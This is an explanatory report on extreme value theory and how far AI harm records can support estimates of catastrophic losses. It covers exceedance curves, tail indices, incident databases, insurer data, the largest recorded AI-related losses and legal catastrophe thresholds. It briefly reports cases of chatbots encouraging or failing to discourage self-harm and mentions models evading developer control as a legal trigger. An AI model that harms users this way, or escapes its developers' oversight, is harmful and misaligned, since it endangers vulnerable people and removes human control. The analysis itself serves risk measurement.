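# Extreme value theory and AI harm data: how far past severity can be extrapolated

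## The question and the statistical ideas behind it

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set of observations and with values larger than any yet observed. Hydrologists use it to estimate how often a river will rise above a given height, and insurers use it to estimate how often a claim will exceed a given sum. The events of interest are rare or absent in the data, so counting past occurrences gives a poor estimate or none. The analyst instead fits a curve to the larger observations and extends it to sizes that few or no observations reach.

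*Extreme Value Distributions* (Kotz and Nadarajah, 2000) traces the systematic theory to Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz, who introduced the idea of a distribution of a sample's largest value in 1922, and to Ronald Fisher and L. H. C. Tippett, who showed in 1928 that this distribution can approach only three shapes as the sample grows. Tippett applied the result to the strength of yarn, according to *Statistics of Weather and Climate Extremes*, a guide from the US atmospheric research consortium UCAR, and Emil Gumbel applied the theory to floods in the 1940s.

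For harm from artificial intelligence, the practical question is how to use a few years of recorded losses to estimate the yearly rate of a far larger one. Comparing one lawsuit with two past disasters shows how much larger that loss could be. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google for at least $110 million over false statements in an AI-generated search overview, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. That sum is a claim, not a proven loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance whose lead author works for an AI underwriting company, compares the worst AI catastrophes with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the COVID-19 pandemic. It puts the US losses from those events at roughly $150 billion and $20 trillion in 2026 dollars, or about 1,400 and 180,000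 times the Wolf River claim.

### Severity, rate and the exceedance curve

Severity is the size of one event's harm, in money or in deaths. The choice of unit affects which events rank as most severe. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* ranks 119 wars between 1816 and 1980 by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries that fought. The 1932–1935 war between Paraguay and Bolivia comes first, at 382, ahead of the First World War at 142 and the Second at 106. A ranking by total deaths would look very different. Claims about the largest AI harms likewise have to state their unit before anyone can check them.

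*Modeling Extreme Events*, a Society of Actuaries article for insurance statisticians, recommends modeling how often events happen separately from how large they are. Multiplying the yearly rate of events above a threshold by the fraction of them that reach a given severity gives the yearly rate of events at least that severe. For example, if 20 losses a year exceed $1 million and one in a hundred of those reaches $100 million, losses of at least $100 million occur at a rate of 0.2 a year. Plotting this rate for every severity gives the exceedance curve. The curve never rises as severity increases, because every loss above $100 million is also a loss above $10 million.

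The return period is one divided by the yearly rate, which is five years in this example. If the rate stays constant, an event with a return period of 100 years has about a 1% chance of occurring in any year and about a 26% chance of occurring at least once in 30 years. The term misleads people because it suggests that events occur at regular intervals.

Analysts usually draw the exceedance curve on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value by ten. Losses of $1 million and $100 billion then fit on one chart, as do rates of ten a year and one in ten thousand years. The shape of the curve on these axes also shows what kind of tail the data have.

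### Light and heavy tails

The tail is the part of a distribution that covers the largest values. Newman illustrates how much tails can differ by comparing people's heights with the populations of towns. The tallest adult man on record was 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. The largest US city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. Heights cluster around a typical value and soon become extremely rare above it, whereas town sizes have no typical value in that sense.

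*Extreme Value Theory* (Danielsson, 2015) describes three kinds of tail, which correspond to Fisher and Tippett's three shapes. Some distributions stop at a finite maximum. Others, such as the normal distribution, decline exponentially, and their exceedance curves bend ever more steeply downward on logarithmic axes. Both count here as light tails. A heavy tail declines more slowly, as a power of severity, and its exceedance curve approaches a straight line on logarithmic axes.

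The steepness of that line is the tail index, α. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, write the probability that a loss X exceeds x as

$$P(X > x) = \frac{L(x)}{x^{\alpha}}$$

where L is a function that barely changes at large x: for any fixed multiple t, the ratio L(tx)/L(x) approaches 1. Far enough out, then, multiplying severity by ten divides the rate by about 10 to the power α. If α is 2, the rate falls by a factor of 100. If α is 1 it falls by a factor of 10, and if α is 0.7 by a factor of only about 5. In the example above, where a $100 million loss has a return period of five years, a $1 billion loss would have a return period of 500 years, 50 years or 25 years respectively. (The generalized Pareto distribution, the family of curves that the standard method fits to losses above a threshold, has a heavy tail of this kind whenever its shape parameter ξ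 is positive, and α is then 1/ξ.)

A smaller α means a heavier tail, and small values are common for disasters. Chen and Wang collect published estimates of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear power accidents and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. They list no estimate for AI losses.

Data that follow a straight line within the observed range may not follow it beyond that range. For example, the burnt areas of US wildfires span six orders of magnitude, and Newman thinks they may follow a power law that gives way to a faster, exponential decline among the largest fires. He also warns that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, and that a power law is only one of several distributions that might fit a new set of widely spread data.

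### When the average never settles

If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean. We can see why by sorting losses into tenfold bands ($1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million and so on) and working out how much each band adds to the expected yearly loss. When α is 1, each band contains a tenth as many events as the band below it, but each event costs ten times as much, so every band adds the same amount. Because there is no highest band, the sum is infinite. When α is 0.7, each band adds about twice as much as the one below, so the sum is again infinite. When α is 2, each band adds only a tenth as much, and the sum is finite.

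The St. Petersburg lottery is the textbook case. It pays 2 dollars with probability 1/2, 4 dollars with probability 1/4, 8 dollars with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds one dollar to the expected payoff, and there is no last prize, so the expected payoff is infinite. Yet few people would pay more than 20 dollars to play, as Chen and Wang remark. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) adds that the longer someone plays, the more high prizes they are likely to win, so the average payoff per game tends to keep rising with the number of games.

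Any real list of losses has a finite average, even if the distribution behind it has an infinite mean. Newman explains that in this case the average of one sample tells little about the next. Across many samples, most averages will be modest, but a few will be enormous because the sample included one gigantic value. If α were below 1 for AI losses, their average over the first five years would be a weak guide to the next five.

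Money is finite, so no actual loss can be unbounded. Chen and Wang grant this but still defend infinite-mean models because they fit many loss records better. They add that one can impose a maximum loss, but the results may then depend on how this is done, or even be misleading. For example, with α at 0.7, raising the assumed maximum from $1 trillion to $10 trillion roughly doubles the expected loss, even though the data are the same.

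Heavy tails also concentrate harm in a few events. By Newman's formula, if α is 1.1, the most severe fifth of events accounts for about 86% of the total. If α is 1 or below, the share of any top fraction, even the top 1%, approaches 100% as the sample grows. The largest single value grows roughly in proportion to the number of events raised to the power 1/α. With ten times as many events, the largest value is about 3 times as large when α is 2, 10 times when α is 1, and 27 times when α is 0.7. An insurer then loses the usual benefit of size because, as Trout and colleagues point out, when one loss can dwarf all the others, each additional policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium.

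The same growth in the number of events would make the worst AI cases more severe even if the tail, and so α, were unchanged, because more events tend to bring a larger maximum. By Trout and colleagues' own index, which they describe as noisy and short, AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Growth would therefore explain some of the rise that they see as a sign of thickening tails, from a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022, to the Wolf River suit in 2025, to wrongful-death suits that they think could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each. These cases are also prominent examples rather than the most severe from a complete list. Their better argument is that people are giving AI systems more consequential work, so a single failure can do more damage.

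### Three tasks that share one curve

An analyst can use an exceedance curve to describe the recorded losses, to estimate the rate of slightly larger losses, or to estimate the rate of losses orders of magnitude larger. These tasks require very different evidence, but people confuse them, probably because the arithmetic is almost the same.

A hypothetical five-year record contains 100 losses above $1 million, the largest being $100 million. Describing this record means answering questions such as how many losses a year exceeded $10 million, or how quickly losses become rarer as their size increases from $1 million to $50 million. This requires an accurate and reasonably complete list of losses, but not extreme value theory.

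Near extrapolation would be an estimate for a loss of $200 million or $300 million. The record has no loss that large, but it has some half or a third as large, and the estimate assumes only that the curve continues in the same way a little beyond the data. Hydrologists do this when they estimate a flood somewhat higher than any their gauges have recorded. The Society of Actuaries article proposes much the same for health insurers, whose claims above about $250,000 per person are too few to model with ordinary methods. These insurers have already had claims that large and expect more.

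An estimate for a $100 billion loss, a thousand times the largest in the record, would be a far extrapolation. The formula still gives a number, but there are no observations between $100 million and $100 billion, so the answer depends on assuming that the tail keeps the same α across three tenfold steps. Any error in α compounds with each step. According to Danielsson, the central theorem also requires that the distribution not change over time. AI is unlikely to meet this condition. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, which is an eightfold increase over a one-year insurance policy.

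The demand is nevertheless mostly for estimates far beyond past severity. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) names three groups that need them: insurers who price catastrophic exposures, governments that may have to absorb the losses, and AI firms that assess their own operational and legal risks. Insurers worry mainly about very large losses and about many losses at once. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, lists excessive maximum possible losses among the features that make generative AI hard to insure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not an upstream failure that produces a thousand losses at once. *When Does Regulation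 by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that policy limits and exclusions already leave the economy largely without cover for AI catastrophes. Governments therefore need the estimates too. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for correlated AI losses beyond the private market's capacity, modeled on the US scheme for nuclear accidents.

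Counting past events cannot supply the rate of rare catastrophes. If catastrophes happen independently and once in ten years on average, a four-year record has about a two-in-three chance of containing none. If they happen once in a million years, the record will almost certainly contain none. An empty record therefore rules out very high rates but hardly distinguishes between lower ones. Carpenter and colleagues call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". A count covers only the first of their three groups of possible catastrophes: those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet.

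Where loss data are too sparse, estimates have to rely on other evidence. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which models the costs of AI subscriptions, concludes that catastrophe losses in that business are too scarce to calibrate a model directly, and that the only option is to use analogues such as cloud outages and software supply-chain incidents. The US terrorism insurance programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical event. Carpenter and colleagues reproduce its 2024 exercise, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Pricing can still be accurate when data are sparse. Trout and colleagues note that insurers of commercial nuclear power, who had very little data, had priced the risk with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s.

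## What AI incident records provide

To fit a tail, an analyst needs a list of separate losses, each with a size in dollars or deaths, from a source that records most losses above some threshold. Insurers have begun to set money aside for AI-related claims, and public databases now list thousands of AI incidents, but very few of the database entries give the size of the loss.

### Public incident databases

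Much of the research on AI harm draws on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harms and near-harms from AI systems. In principle, each incident is a single event, however many articles cover it. Atherton (2026), in a roundup for the database, counted 148 new incident numbers between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1,618. Some were for recent events, while others were added as editors worked through older reporting, and one cluster consists of reports from Kosovo. A large number of new entries in a quarter may therefore not mean that more incidents than usual happened in that quarter.

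Annotators have rated the severity of some of these incidents in words, from "negligible" to "critical". In one tally, 19 incidents were minor, 12 moderate, 6 severe and 16 unclear. The "severe" label covers incidents in which a small number of people died or nearly died. The annotators also apply a stricter test of AI harm, developed at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. It requires an identifiable victim and a harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. Some incidents in the AI Incident Database fail that test, by the database's own account.

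MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* adds ratings to the same incidents, so it is not a second sample. It covers 1,600 of them, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*. A language model reads the reports and rates each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on ten types of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that human review is becoming impractical as reports multiply. MIT also reports that the model's ratings match expert consensus about as well as two experts' ratings match each other. That is good enough for sorting incidents into broad groups, but less reassuring for a tail estimate, which depends on the few most severe incidents.

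The OECD runs the largest collection of AI incident records. Its monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards (potential dangers) in November 2026, some 1,300 more than in mid-September. Software assembles the entries from news coverage. Users can filter them by type of harm, such as death or physical injury, but these categories don't measure how much harm occurred.

The large total also overstates the number of events. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) describes a search of the monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After duplicates and articles about the problem in general were removed, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth et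 al., 2025), a study of 499 incidents, excluded the monitor because its curation is automatic and its definition of an incident is broader.

Mengesha and colleagues found 12 matches for 2025 in the AI Incident Database. These contained between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, compared with two instances in 2024. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. An analyst who counted each entry as one event would give a single suicide the same weight as a statistic about a whole user base.

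### Why severity ratings cannot replace losses

The generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) describes the amount by which a loss exceeds a threshold. For example, a $30 million loss exceeds a $10 million threshold by $20 million. A severity rating of 5 is higher than a rating of 3, but the difference of 2 is not an amount of harm.

If each step up a rating scale contains a tenth as many incidents as the step below, the tail index α depends on how much more harm each step represents. It is 1 if each step represents ten times as much harm, 0.5 if a hundred times as much, and 2 if about three times as much. The mean is finite only in the last case, although the ratings are identical in all three. Treating the labels 1 to 5 as quantities is no better, because the scale stops at 5 and the fit would tend to find a maximum that reflects this limit rather than a limit on harm.

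*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reproduces a few rows of the MIT data that show how much the ratings compress differences in severity. A 2018 warehouse accident, in which a robot punctured a can of bear spray and 24 workers went to hospital, has a rating of 2 for direct physical harm. The crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people has a rating of 4.

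The study by Giudici and colleagues is the most detailed statistical analysis of these ratings so far. It covers 1,498 incidents from the June 2026 version of the tracker, each rated for direct, indirect and inferred harm of ten types, for a total of 44,940 ratings. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only 10 have a rating of 5. Giudici and colleagues accept that the distances between ratings have no meaning, so instead of fitting a tail distribution they use Gini indices, which measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the ratings.

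Giudici and colleagues rank environmental harm first, with an index of 0.461. By their formula, the index would be about 0.462 if every incident had the same rating. Their separate measure of severity ranks environmental harm last. The category therefore has the highest index because almost all its incidents have the same low rating. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high index does not mean greater severity, and it does not mean a heavy tail either.

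If each rating stood for a known dollar range, an analyst could fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the number of incidents in each range. The top range, however, would have no upper limit and would contain only 10 incidents of direct financial harm. The fields Giudici and colleagues describe include numbers of people but no sums of money, so dollar figures have to come from court filings, company accounts and news reports. Figures mostly appear there because the loss was large or unusual, so a dozen famous cases collected this way are not a sample of all losses above a threshold.

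### What insurers have seen

Insurers do record monetary amounts, but their AI claims are few and mostly confidential. Allianz Commercial published a report on AI losses in November 2026. According to IT-Online, the company is tracking claims worth millions of euros, including claims over accidents that claimants blame on defective AI safety systems in vehicles and shareholder suits over misleading statements about AI. It thinks these cases could easily cost the insurance industry around $100 million. Allianz Suisse's German-language press release, *Gemeldete Schäden KI-Schäden spiegeln tatsächliches Risiko nicht wider*, says the millions are reserves, which are an insurer's estimates of what it will have to pay, so the figures may change before the claims close.

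AI would not yet rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, though that may partly reflect how they classify claims. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes many cyberattacks, business decisions and operational failures in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it. The November report separates four kinds of loss: those that AI causes directly, those in which it helps an attacker, those that arise mainly from a company's conduct around AI, and those that grow because a business depends on AI and has no fallback. A GPD fitted to all four together would mix very different processes. Shareholder suits over AI, for instance, usually concern what executives said about it, and their size depends on the company's share price.

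RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which examines incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings, found that misinformation dominates the incidents and intellectual property dominates the litigation. (In the MIT data, which uses other categories, malicious actors rank first with 567 incidents and misinformation fourth with 196.) Because of this mismatch, a tail estimate that took its yearly rate from incident databases and its loss sizes from lawsuits would multiply the frequency of one kind of event by the cost of another. RAND also identifies five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across several lines of insurance, which a list of individual claims would not show.

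Trout and colleagues make the strongest claim that the tail is getting heavier. They cite the sequence of lawsuits already described, experiments in which AI capabilities improved faster than reliability and safety, and Anthropic's Mythos models, which found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. These are good reasons to expect larger losses, but they do not measure α, and Trout and colleagues write only that the loss distribution "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody controls the risk. They also estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, so harm may be getting less frequent per use even as the worst cases become more severe.

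No one appears to have published a GPD fit to losses from AI incidents, in money or in deaths. Any value of α quoted for AI harm is therefore an assumption or comes from another hazard, such as cyber losses.

### The largest recorded harms

The usual example of a large AI-enabled loss is the 2024 fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm. An employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues, then transferred HK$200 million (about $25 million). Hong Kong police described the scheme and Arup confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images, so AI's role is well established. However, the same criminals might have succeeded with forged emails, as other fraudsters have.

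An earlier fraud may have been larger. In a US court filing that Forbes reported in 2021, investigators from the United Arab Emirates alleged that thieves had cloned a company director's voice to obtain $35 million from a branch manager in Hong Kong. The evidence for the cloning is much weaker than in the Arup case.

A later case provides a larger figure than Arup, with firmer evidence. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assessed compensatory damages of $129 million for a 2019 crash in which a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed one person and seriously injured another. The jury held Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds, and it imposed a further $200 million in punitive damages, which punish the company and do not measure the harm. Tesla disputes the verdict, but the crash is still probably the best candidate for the largest single-event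 loss in which a court has found that an AI system played a material part, though confidential settlements could conceal larger losses.

Larger losses can be included only by broadening the definition of an AI incident. Zillow, a US property company, wrote down $304 million in one quarter of 2021 after overpaying for houses with the help of a pricing model, but that loss built up over thousands of purchases rather than in a single incident. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, but the company's copying caused that harm, not the behavior of an AI system.

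Death counts depend even more on what is counted as AI. The 737 Max crash that killed 189 people is in the AI Incident Database because automated flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Most people would not call that software AI, because it followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. The confirmed death tolls from systems that clearly are AI are far smaller. The Florida jury's case involved one death, as did the 2018 collision in Arizona between an Uber test vehicle and a pedestrian. US investigators found failings in both the Uber vehicle's software and its human supervision. Three people died in China in March 2025 when a Xiaomi car hit a barrier seconds after its driver-assistance system had handed back control. The system was clearly involved, but it is uncertain how much it was to blame.

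Including military targeting could overturn this ranking. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that Israeli forces had used a machine-learning system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for attack. Israel's army disputes that account, and the number of deaths in any one strike is hard to connect to the system's output. The figure of three deaths is therefore a cautious one that covers only civilian accidents.

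### How far away the catastrophe definitions are

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. None of the harms described above would qualify, regardless of size.

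New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Legislators have since revised the Act to follow California's SB 53, so SB 53's figures are a more reliable guide to the version that takes effect in January 2027. Developers' figures are much higher. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, gave nearly the same figures as examples of catastrophe.

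Each ratio in the table is a threshold divided by one of three recorded harms: the Arup loss of $25 million, the Florida crash damages of $129 million or the three deaths in the Xiaomi crash. Orders of magnitude are in parentheses. The table uses $200 billion for "hundreds of billions" and 2,000 for "thousands", the lowest literal readings.

| Definition or scenario | Money | Multiple of Arup | Multiple of Florida crash | People | Multiple of three deaths |
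|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | over $1 billion | 40 (1.6) | 8 (0.9) | over 50 | 17 (1.2) |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | $1 billion | 40 (1.6) | 8 (0.9) | 100 | 33 (1.5) |
| Trout and colleagues, societal-scale loss | over $50 billion | 2,000 (3.3) | 390 (2.6) | none given | – |
| OpenAI (2025), Anthropic (2023) | hundreds of billions | 8,000 (3.9) | 1,600 (3.2) | thousands | 670 (2.8) |
| Loss on the scale of COVID-19 in the US | $20 trillion | 800,000 (5.9) | 155,000 (5.2) | none given | – |

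The legal thresholds are thus roughly one or two orders of magnitude above the record, and the developers' thresholds about three or four. The comparison for numbers of people is rough because the laws and OpenAI's framework also count serious injuries. It also depends on excluding the 737 Max. With 189 deaths as the starting point, the record would exceed both legal thresholds, and 2,000 would be only 11 times higher.

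New reporting laws will do little to fill this gap. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to only a few developers, cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events, and do not require public disclosure. The EU requires a wider group of companies to report serious incidents, but nobody has to combine or publish the reports. To estimate the tail, researchers need records of losses of $5 million, $50 million and $500 million, and no AI-specific law requires companies to publish those.

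### How the records distort a fitted tail

If every loss is equally likely to be recorded, under-reporting lowers the estimated rate of losses but does not affect α. However, news coverage favours dramatic events. If the chance of a report doubles with each tenfold increase in severity, the fitted α will be about 0.3 too low, so a true α of 1.2, which implies a finite mean, would be estimated as 0.9, which implies an infinite one. Secret settlements of the largest claims would instead make the fitted α too high. Past rates are also a poor guide to future ones because exposure changes, meaning how much people use AI and for what. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Pooling the years gives a failure rate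 of 40%, although the rate fell from 60% to 33%. If people also give AI more consequential work, an α fitted to the pooled severities will not describe either year. Disputes over attribution matter most for the largest losses, because a few of these strongly influence α and companies have the strongest reasons to contest them. For example, the largest death toll is 189 if the 737 Max counts as AI and 3 if it does not.

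## How peaks-over-threshold fitting works

If we had a complete list of AI losses in dollars, without the gaps and biases just described, the standard way to estimate its tail would be peaks over threshold. The analyst chooses a threshold u, sets aside every loss below it, and estimates separately how many losses a year exceed u and by how much. The analyst leaves out the smaller losses because they are usually far more numerous, so a curve fitted to the whole list would mostly match them and could be badly wrong about the largest.

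This section uses an invented record of 20 losses above $1 million over five years, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

### The theorem behind the method

De Haan (1971), in *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times*, starts with a light bulb that has already burned for t hours and considers how much longer it will last. The same reasoning applies to losses. Given that a loss has passed $1 million, how much further does it go? The amount above the threshold is the excess, y. If F(x) is the probability that a loss X is at most x, the chance that an excess is larger than y is

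$$P(X-u>y \mid X>u)=\frac{1-F(u+y)}{1-F(u)}$$

F is unknown, so an analyst can't calculate this ratio directly but can approximate it using the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. For a very wide class of distributions, the excesses over a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), whatever the rest of F looks like.

In symbols, let F_u(y) be the probability that an excess over u is at most y, let G be the GPD with shape ξ and scale σ(u), and let x_F be the largest possible loss, which may be infinite. Then, for some ξ and some choice of σ(u),

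$$\lim_{u \to x_F}\ \sup_{0 \le y < x_F-u} \left| F_u(y) - G_{\xi,\sigma(u)}(y) \right| = 0$$

The expression after the limit sign is the largest difference, over all possible excesses, between the true distribution of excesses and the GPD. It shrinks to zero as the threshold rises towards the largest possible loss.

*An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values* (Coles, 2001) states the theorem for independent draws from a single distribution. AI losses could easily violate independence, since one upstream failure can cause many losses at once. One remedy is to combine losses that share a cause. *Extreme Values* (Smith and Weissman) describes an oil company's 425 insurance claims, which analysts reduced to 393 by grouping claims from the same event. *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach* (Bücher and Zhou, 2018) states that if some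 clusters remain, the fitted distribution still converges on the right one as data accumulate, but with more random error, and that return periods typically need a further correction for clustering.

In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) let the rate, scale and tail index vary with time and with each company's characteristics, so the losses don't all have to follow a single distribution. This is sensible with thousands of losses, but 20 would hardly be enough to estimate the extra parameters.

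The distribution must also belong to a domain of attraction. This means that the distribution of the largest of n draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches one of Fisher and Tippett's three shapes as n grows. Pickands proved that this condition is both necessary and sufficient, so a distribution that fails it has no GPD limit.

Few familiar distributions fail the condition. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, writes that all common continuous distributions satisfy it, while *Functional Peaks-over-threshold Analysis* (2020) more cautiously calls it "broadly but not universally satisfied". One exception is a distribution whose chance of exceeding x falls only as one over the logarithm of x, which is more slowly than any negative power of x.

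Death counts need some care because they are whole numbers, so the exceedance curve falls in steps. If each additional death halved the exceedance rate, the steps would never become small relative to the remaining tail, and there would be no limit, by de Haan's results. With a heavy tail, the steps do become relatively small. Going from 200 deaths to 201 barely changes the exceedance rate, so counting in whole numbers matters little at that scale.

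### How high is high enough?

The theorem describes a limit. It guarantees that the approximation becomes good somewhere up the tail, but gives no height at which this happens.

The approximation improves as the threshold u rises in one of Coles's textbook cases, where F(x) = exp(−1/x) and the limiting GPD has ξ = 1 and σ = u. Under the GPD, a value above the threshold has a 50% chance of being more than twice the threshold. The true chance is 62% when u is 1, 51% when u is 10 and 50.1% when u is 100. A threshold of 10 is therefore adequate for this question, but we can tell only because we know F.

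The speed of convergence depends on the distribution. Bücher and Zhou explain that data already following a GPD need no limiting approximation, whereas convergence is very slow for the normal distribution. Danielsson warns that no rule determines where the estimates become inaccurate. The method may work for the most extreme 5% of observations in some datasets and be unreliable even for the most extreme 0.1% in others. In practice, analysts use judgement and diagnostic plots to choose a high threshold, then assume that the GPD holds exactly above it, an assumption that *Extremal dependence analysis of network sessions* (2009) states explicitly.

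The theorem also limits only the absolute difference between the GPD's probabilities and the true ones, so a small difference can still be a large relative error for a rare event. A difference of 0.001 hardly matters if the estimated chance is 50%, but if the GPD gives a chance of 0.001, the true chance could be anywhere from zero to 0.002. A threshold high enough to describe moderately large losses may therefore be too low for estimating the rate of enormous ones.

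Coles accepts that extrapolating beyond the data requires "a leap of faith". He argues that engineers and insurers need the numbers anyway, and that a method with some theoretical rationale is better than one with none. This is a good reason to choose a GPD over an arbitrary curve, but it is no reason to think a particular extrapolation is accurate.

### The generalized Pareto distribution

The GPD gives the chance that an excess is larger than y as

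$$P(X-u>y \mid X>u)=\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale parameter σ has the same unit as the losses, here dollars, and the shape parameter ξ has no unit. Analysts often estimate both by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed excesses most probable.

The sign of ξ determines the kind of tail. If u and σ are both $1 million, the chance that a loss above $1 million also exceeds $10 million depends on ξ.

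If ξ is negative, losses have a maximum at u − σ/ξ. With ξ = −0.5 the maximum is $3 million, so a $10 million loss is impossible. A maximum can make sense for a physical quantity such as material strength, or for insurance claims under a policy limit. It can also mislead, since a short record may produce a negative estimate of ξ by chance.

If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), the exponential distribution. Losses have no maximum, but large ones quickly become very rare, and the chance of passing $10 million is about 1 in 8,000. The exponential is also de Haan's special case in which the bulb's age makes no difference. However large a loss already is, the distribution of the remaining amount is the same.

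If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, with α = 1/ξ. With ξ = 1, the chance of passing $10 million is 1 in 10. The further loss tends to increase with the amount already lost, so a loss that has reached $100 million is likely to grow by much more than one that has just reached $1 million.

The mean excess is σ/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1, and infinite when ξ is 1 or more. Smith and Weissman call values above 1 unrealistic in most practical applications, and report that analysts who fit yearly maxima commonly restrict ξ to between −1 and 1. But *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2024) describes an infinite mean as typical of cyber losses. If AI losses resemble cyber losses, software with that restriction would impose a finite mean where the true mean may be infinite. The 2021 cyber study instead builds in a heavy tail whatever the data, because it models the logarithm of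 α, which keeps α positive.

### From loss sizes to yearly rates

The GPD describes only the sizes of exceedances, so the analyst also needs their rate. Smith and Weissman combine the two in what they call the Poisson-GPD model. The number of exceedances in a year follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the usual model for events that happen independently at a constant average rate. Each excess is an independent draw from the same GPD.

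In the invented record, 20 losses in five years give λ = 4 a year. Even if the rate never changed, years with two or six losses would be ordinary. A far more uneven record, such as 18 losses in one year and two in total across the other four, would suggest that losses cluster or that the rate is changing. Malavasi and colleagues mention the negative binomial distribution as an alternative when counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows.

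Multiplying λ by the chance that an exceedance passes x gives the yearly rate of losses above x, written here as Λ(x):

$$\Lambda(x)=\lambda\left(1+\frac{\xi (x-u)}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

This is the exceedance curve for severities above u. The return period of a loss of size x is 1/Λ(x). The chance of at least one such loss in a year is 1 − exp(−Λ(x)), which is close to Λ(x) when the rate is low.

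We can also start with a return period of T years and find the severity that corresponds to it, called the return level. Setting Λ(x) equal to 1/T gives

$$\left(1+\frac{\xi (x_T-u)}{\sigma}\right)^{1/\xi}=\lambda T$$

and solving for the severity gives

$$x_T=u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[(\lambda T)^{\xi}-1\right]$$

When ξ is zero, the return level is u + σ ln(λT). In both cases, λT is the expected number of exceedances in T years, and on average one of them is more severe than the return level.

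Coles fits the model to a real record of 48 years of daily rainfall. He sets the threshold at 30 mm, which 152 of the 17,531 days exceed, or about 3.2 days a year. The fitted values are ξ = 0.184 and σ = 7.44 mm, and the formula gives a 100-year return level of about 106 mm. That return period is roughly twice the length of the record, and the fit uses more than seven times as many exceedances as the invented list of AI losses contains.

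Return levels assume constant conditions, so Coles considers it more realistic to describe a 1,000-year level as one with a low probability of occurring in a given year under current conditions.

### What changes when the threshold rises

Suppose the GPD holds exactly above u, and the analyst raises the threshold to a higher value v. The chance that a loss above v has an excess larger than y is the chance of passing v + y divided by the chance of passing v:

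$$\left(\frac{1+\xi (v-u+y)/\sigma_u}{1+\xi (v-u)/\sigma_u}\right)^{-1/\xi}=\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma_u+\xi (v-u)}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The right-hand side is another GPD with the same ξ. Only the scale has changed, from σ at u to

$$\sigma_v=\sigma_u+\xi (v-u)$$

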